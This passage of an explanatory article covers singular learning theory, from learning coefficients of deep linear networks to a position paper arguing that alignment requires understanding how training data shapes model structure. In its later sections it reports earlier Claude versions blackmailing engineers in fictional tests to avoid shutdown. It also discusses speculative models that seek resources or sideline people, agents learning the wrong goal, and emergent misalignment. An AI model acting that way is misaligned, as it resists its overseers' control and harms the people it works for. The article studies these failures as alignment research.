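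where *a* is what remains of *S* after subtracting the largest multiple of ℓ below it. The multiplicity is *a*(ℓ − *a*) + 1. It is hard to see any geometry in this expression, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi started their project in order to understand it better.

They treated the matrices as a representation of a quiver. A quiver is a directed graph, and a representation puts a vector space at each vertex and a linear map on each arrow. For *N* + 1 vertices in a row, a representation is a list of weight matrices. Two lists are equivalent if a change of basis in each layer turns one into the other. By a theorem of Peter Gabriel, every list breaks into intervals. An interval is a one-dimensional signal that starts at one layer, passes unchanged through the next few and then stops. The product of the matrices is zero exactly when no interval runs from the first layer to the last. Only finitely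 many combinations of intervals fit the given widths, so the lists with product zero fall into finitely many equivalence classes.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi wanted to find the codimension *C* of the largest components (the number of parameters minus their dimension) and the number θ of such components. *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) gives three reasons why the product of two 2 × 2 matrices might be zero: the first matrix is zero, the second is zero, or both have rank at most 1 and the second sends the image of the first to zero. The corresponding components have codimensions 4, 4 and 3, so the third is the largest.

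For general widths, one can find *C* by arranging the widths in increasing order and choosing where to cut the signals. The narrowest layer has *d*₀ units, so *d*₀ signals could run through the whole network, and each needs exactly one cut. If *eᵢ* is the number of signals cut at the *i*th matrix, the codimension is a quadratic function of the *eᵢ*. *C* is the minimum of this function, and θ is the number of ways to reach it. With three layers of equal width *d*, the function is *e*₁² + *e*₁*e*₂ + *e*₂², where *e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d*.

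For widths (1,1,1), there is one signal, and cutting it at either matrix gives 1. So *C* = 1 and θ = 2, and the two components are the two crossing lines. For widths (2,2,2), cutting both signals at the same matrix gives 4 and cutting one at each gives 3. So *C* = 3 and θ = 1, which agrees with the list above.

This method requires *C* and θ to stay the same when one reorders the widths, which is far from obvious. A network with widths (2,2,3) has 10 parameters, and its set of minima for *B* = 0 has three components. With widths (2,3,2), there are 12 parameters and two components, but *C* = 4 and θ = 2 in both cases. The proof uses equivariant cohomology, which takes the changes of basis into account, and adds up contributions from the families using a method for which the paper cites Atiyah and Bott's 1983 work on vector bundles, among others. The result is a power series that starts with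 θ*q^C* and stays the same when the widths are reordered. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expected that a purely algebraic proof exists but did not have one.

For increasing or decreasing widths, their paper also describes the largest components themselves. Koncki and Rimányi extended the description to widths in any order.

### Half the codimension

An explicit formula for *C* let Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi compare it with Aoyagi's result, and the two matched:

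λ = *C*/2

The equation holds for every matrix *B* that the network can represent, where *C* is now the codimension of the set of tuples with product *B*. It replaces Aoyagi's expression with a statement about dimension, but the argument still relies on Aoyagi's proof for the value of λ.

When *B* = 0, λ is 1/2 for widths (1,1,1) and 3/2 for widths (2,2,2). A regular model with the same 8 parameters as the (2,2,2) network has λ = 4. With 1,000 data points, the expected error is, to leading order, 0.0015 for the network and 0.004 for the regular model. The network's advantage is smaller if *B* has rank 1 or 2, because then *C* = 4 and λ = 2, which gives an expected error of 0.002.

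If all layers have width *d* and there are more than *d* matrices, then *C* = *d*(*d* + 1)/2 for *B* = 0, and adding more matrices does not change it. For example, a network of 100 matrices of size 10 × 10 has 10,000 parameters but a λ of only 27.5.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi called deep linear networks "mildly singular". For any non-negative analytic function that reaches zero, λ is at most half the codimension of its set of zeros, and the term fits because deep linear networks always reach this bound. Other functions can fall below it. The function *w*⁴ vanishes at a single point of the line, so half the codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/4 because the function is so flat there. In the example with two crossing lines, λ is 1/2 both at ordinary points and at the crossing, where only the multiplicity rises, from 1 to 2. In the example with three lines, the crossing lowers λ to 1/3. Pepin Lehalleur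 and Rimányi expected λ = *C*/2 to hold locally at every optimal setting too, but left this for later work.

### Limits of the theory

The formulas above assume that the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, which few real models can. Pepin Lehalleur noted that one can otherwise subtract the minimum from *K* and proceed as before, but that the formulas then fail in general. Watanabe's remedy is a condition called relatively finite variance, which requires the mean log-ratio between the best distribution and any other in the model to be at least a fixed multiple of the mean of its square. This implies that all the best parameter settings give the same distribution. The newer calculations still depend on assumptions like these. Aoyagi assumes relatively finite variance, and Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, assumes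 that the model can represent the true distribution.

ReLU networks are a problem because the theory requires *K* to be analytic, and a ReLU has a corner at zero. Pepin Lehalleur suggested that one could rebuild the theory in a broader kind of geometry, which would take considerable technical work, or ignore the problem, which "seems to work well empirically". Aoyagi found learning coefficients for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the inputs into regions according to which units are active. For smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as the swish function, Kurumadani proved upper bounds on λ, again with one hidden layer. The bounds match known exact values when there is a single input, but are too high in some cases with more inputs. General formulas for such networks remain largely unknown, and today's language models are much more complicated.

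All of these statements also concern the limit of unlimited data. Murfet made the same point to Filan, saying that the theory does not control the smaller terms, so they could hide a predicted effect even in a toy model. Pepin Lehalleur replied that classical theory has the same problem, often in a worse form, since its formulas need very large samples to be meaningful when a regular model is close to a singular one. He added that Watanabe's proofs contain bounds for every *n*, though he knew of nobody who had applied them, and that experiments on small models agree with the theory at reasonable sample sizes. The experiments are the most persuasive reply, but they cover only the models that people have tested.

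The remaining limit is that the theorem behind the estimator of the local learning coefficient applies when *w*\* is an optimal setting, but training usually stops somewhere else. Pepin Lehalleur called it a "mystery" that the estimate still behaves like a consistent measure of complexity, and asked what it measures geometrically. Researchers have used the estimate to detect developmental stages and, as Kurumadani notes, to follow how the attention heads of language models specialise. These empirical results show that the estimate is useful, but they do not yet explain what it measures away from a minimum.

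## The argument that alignment requires understanding how data shapes models

In the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use SLT to argue that aligning advanced AI requires understanding how patterns in the training data produce structure inside a model, and how that structure determines how the model behaves in new situations. "Structure" here means the algorithms and representations that the model acquires during training.

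### From training data to behaviour

Developers align models today by fine-tuning them on chosen examples of good answers, or by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that these methods work by changing the data the model learns from, so they affect its internal workings only indirectly.

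The data then influence which structures form and in what order. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first and most robustly. Small language models start with common pairs of adjacent words and only later learn to match nested brackets.

These structures determine how the model generalises, but the training data may not settle which of them the model acquires. Wang and Murfet (2026) give an example in *Patterning*, using a task from Li and colleagues (2025). Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learn to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(". A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting whether the numbers of opening and closing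 brackets match. The two rules give opposite answers on the omitted strings. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different rules.

No test drawn from the training distribution could distinguish these networks. A test separates two solutions only if it includes inputs on which they differ, and nobody can list all such inputs for a general system in wide use. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore think that testing alone cannot assure safety. It is hard to dispute that a model's behaviour depends on its internal structure, but it is more ambitious to claim that people can describe this structure well enough to predict the behaviour.

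### When the simpler solution wins

The paper's central mechanism, known in Watanabe's theory as internal model selection, suggests that even data that completely specify the right behaviour might not solve the problem.

Suppose a network could settle on either of two solutions. One is aligned and accurate but complex, while the other is simpler, slightly less accurate and misaligned. Let Δλ be the difference in their local learning coefficients and Δℓ the extra average loss of the simple solution. Applying the free energy formula to the region around each solution and subtracting gives

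log (probability of simple / probability of accurate) ≈ Δλ log *n* − Δℓ *n*

if the smaller terms cancel. The posterior therefore favours the simple solution as long as

*n*/log *n* < Δλ/Δℓ

If the complexity gap is 10 and the loss gap is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000. With 1,000 examples, the complexity term favours the simple solution by 69 and the loss term counts against it by only 10. The two terms balance near *n* = 9,100. By 20,000 examples they are 99 and 200, so the accurate solution is strongly favoured. It is always favoured eventually, because the loss term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term only logarithmically, but the switch can require many examples. With a loss gap of 0.001, it comes near *n* = 117,000.

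In alignment, the loss gap between the intended solution and a simpler one could easily be small. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a case in which a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications make the aligned behaviour the unique best solution. Representing every edge case and moral distinction takes a complex model. A shortcut that handles ordinary cases is simpler, and if it adds one unit of loss on one example in a hundred, the average gap is 0.01. A learner with a limited sample may then still settle on the shortcut, even though the data specify the aligned behaviour perfectly. If the shortcut fits the data equally well, as counting does in the bracket task, it comes out ahead under the formula however large the sample.

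The paper also considers simple patterns that are dangerous in themselves. Gaining resources helps with almost any goal, so a model may encounter this pattern throughout its data and encode it robustly. A highly capable model might also learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and sideline them without openly contradicting them. These examples are speculative. The inequality shows that training can favor a simple solution, but not that misaligned solutions are usually simpler, and the paper does not compare λ for aligned and misaligned versions of a model.

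### From Bayesian learning to SGD

The inequality describes a Bayesian learner, but developers train networks with SGD. To connect the two, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that SGD after *t* steps tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours at some sample size *n*, which grows with *t*. The figure of 9,100 is therefore not a number of training steps.

Their main evidence comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, in which Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each sequence consisted of 16 pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* was a list of eight numbers and *y* was a weighted sum of them plus noise. To predict the next *y*, the network had to work out the weights from the earlier pairs. Each set of weights was one task. Carroll and colleagues trained networks on fixed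 lists of *M* tasks, with *M* ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one network on an unlimited supply of tasks.

A network has two good strategies. It can memorise the *M* tasks and average them, weighted by how well each fits the pairs so far, or it can use ridge regression, a standard method of estimating weights that also works for tasks outside the list. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution for any finite *M*, but as *M* grows, this advantage shrinks and the complexity of memorising should rise. The theory therefore predicts that networks will memorise at once when *M* is small, use ridge regression before memorising when *M* is intermediate, and stay with ridge regression for a very long time when *M* is large.

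The networks broadly followed this pattern. For *M* between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialised. For *M* of 362 or more, the networks came to behave like ridge regression and stayed that way. The local learning coefficient of the memorising networks rose with *M*, and passed that of ridge regression at about the smallest *M* for which networks approached ridge regression before specialising.

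The match is only qualitative. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks stopped rising above *M* = 32, which Carroll and colleagues found surprising. More importantly, a Bayesian learner should always abandon ridge regression eventually, and the networks trained on many tasks never did. The experiments did not settle whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. The simpler solution was the one that coped with new tasks here, but a bias towards simplicity can help or harm, depending on what the developers want.

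Pepin Lehalleur was already cautious about this step in a 2024 online discussion. Commenting on another researcher's view of deep learning, Pepin Lehalleur took it to imply that the training path strongly affects which weights a network ends up with, but hardly affects the function it computes. Pepin Lehalleur thought this was incompatible with simply equating SGD with Bayesian learning, but doubted that anyone equated the two beyond toy models. The more modest hope was that the local geometry of the loss controls how structures form, and that the local learning coefficient is the most important quantity but not the only one. Wang and Murfet still call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis, though one with some theoretical and experimental support.

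### Learning to read

The position paper proposes two research programmes. Interpretability, or "learning to read", would find the structure inside trained models and connect it to a mathematical theory of generalisation. Patterning, or "learning to write", would work out which data produce a desired structure.

Two months later, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool for reading networks called the susceptibility. It measures how strongly one part of a network, usually an attention head, would respond to a small change in the training data. An attention head brings in information from earlier in the text. The researchers sample values of the head's weights near the trained ones, much as in estimating the local learning coefficient. For each sample they record the loss on ordinary data, and how much better or worse the network does on one chosen token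 (a word or word fragment) in its context. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities. By a standard argument from statistical physics, it also gives the rate at which the head's average excess loss would change if that token became slightly more common in the data, so one can predict the response without changing the data or retraining.

Baker and colleagues applied this to the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters. The dominant pattern accounted for over 95% of the variation and concerned where words begin and end. The second accounted for under 2%, but it picked out the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated sequences. For example, once "the cat" has appeared in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". The same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined. Researchers had already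 found this circuit by other methods, so the result is more a check on the tool than a discovery. The tool's main weakness is the sampling, because the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found responses to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular fields. According to Wang and Murfet, half of the clusters it found match features identified in a larger model using a different technique, the sparse autoencoder.

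### Learning to write

Wang and Murfet run the same calculation backwards. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small reweighting *dh* of the data changes the measurements of internal structure by *dμ* = χ *dh*. To change the structure, they choose *dμ* and solve for the smallest *dh* that produces it.

They first used this on the induction circuit, retraining the small language model with different weights on the tokens most closely tied to it. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when they removed those tokens from the loss. Doubling or quadrupling the tokens' weight made the heads form sooner, and with quadrupled weight the networks often had three heads instead of the usual one or two. In the runs that Wang and Murfet compared, every reweighted network did worse on the original data than the unmodified one.

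The bracket task was a harder test, because the aim was to choose between two algorithms. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the complexity of one rule more than the other. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings (correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end) | 0.004 |
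| With more "almost equal" strings (bracket counts that differ by two) | 0.497 |

Both rules classify all the added strings correctly, so the new data changed how the networks behaved on kinds of input they had never seen. This is the effect the position paper describes, and the theory helped to find the data that produced it. But the method worked much better for the wrong rule, making every network count while moving the average only part of the way towards correct nesting. Wang and Murfet attribute this to the rarity of "almost nested" strings in the original data. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to make counting more complex, but they worked mainly by making nesting simpler.

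The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect better methods to reduce this, and they describe the applications to alignment as "prospective".

### Models that shape their own data

Reinforcement learning complicates this because an agent's actions determine what it sees next, and so affect the data it learns from. An agent that never opens a door, for example, learns nothing about the room behind it. The standard results of SLT assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that any adequate theory must also cover reinforcement learning.

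*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) took a step in that direction. It replaced the loss with regret, which measures how far an agent's policy falls short of the best one, and proved that the local learning coefficient again governs where a generalised posterior concentrates. In a simple grid world, training moved in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Wang and Murfet use the theory to suggest why an agent might learn the wrong goal. If a reward of cheese is usually in the corner, "go to the corner" may be simpler than "go to the cheese", and the posterior may favour it despite its higher regret. A grid world is much simpler than the settings in which language models are trained to act as agents, but the result shows that the basic trade-off between simplicity and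 regret can occur in reinforcement learning.

### Whether empirical methods are enough

The position paper addresses two objections. The more pressing is that alignment may not need a theory. Machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost no understanding of how internal structure leads to generalisation. Trial and error also produced RLHF, which turned raw text predictors into useful assistants. On this view, developers can keep testing models and correcting the faults they find.

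Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with an analogy to the steam engine, which Hoogland later used in the September talk. Tinkering was enough until engineers pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, when thermodynamics became necessary for safety. The authors expect advanced AI to push the world similarly far from the conditions it was trained in. The analogy is a reasonable warning, but we can't learn from it when theory will become necessary for AI, or whether SLT is the right theory.

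Pepin Lehalleur made a more specific argument in comments from 2024. People can usually discover the important variables of an ordinary physical system through simple observation. A neural network has so many dimensions that we can observe it only through mathematical tools. The loss is clearly one important variable, but he argued that if it were the only one, training would be much more chaotic than it is. On this view, developmental interpretability is a search for the other important variables.

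Later evidence shows that shaping data can work very well without the theory. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. When about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate at which the model chose the misaligned option in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22%. The benefit survived later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the final rates were 9% for the model with the added documents and 34% for the ordinary one. The tests were simple, with two options per question, but this is a large effect from an easy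 intervention.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic. Earlier versions had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how it should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas worked even better on a group of similar tests, and also improved results on a broader alignment assessment.

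AI systems can now do some of this trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on held-out tests and larger models, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is perhaps the strongest evidence for the empirical view, though it covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure.

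The same work also contains clear failures to generalise. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations closely resembling the test scenarios, and the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding good reasoning to the answers brought it down to about 3%. But training so close to the test did not reduce misalignment in separate audits, and they warned that it could hide the problem without solving it. Tice and colleagues found that documents about badly behaved AI raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% on the topics they covered, but had no effect on other topics. After further training, the model trained on these documents was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Their positive documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly.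 Tice and colleagues had no clear explanation for several of these training dynamics.

Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic similarly reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These results weaken the claim that progress on alignment requires a deep theory. But they support the paper's account of the problem, since researchers still have to find out by experiment which data will generalise. Testing exposed the failures in these studies only because someone had thought to run the right audit.

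### Whether the understanding is within reach

The other objection is that this understanding may be unattainable. A large network could be a tangle of partial programs and rules of thumb with no compact description. Even if researchers understood much of it, they might miss the part that mattered for safety. If so, effort would be better spent on deployment safeguards and policy.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be intractable. They reply that sparse autoencoders have already found rich, interpretable structure in large language models, and that larger models might even be easier to interpret if they converge on simpler shared structures. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington on the interior of the stars, which once seemed impossible to study.

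In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term programme to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. These decisions by two leading research teams suggest that a complete account of how a large model works is not close.

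But Lindsey's reasons also show why partial understanding is becoming more valuable. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also wants to use interpretability to anticipate how training will affect alignment, which is the position paper's question on a shorter timescale. The difficulty for the SLT-based approach is now scale. Researchers have estimated local learning coefficients in models with around a billion parameters, but Wang and Murfet's patterning experiments used language models with only 3 million.
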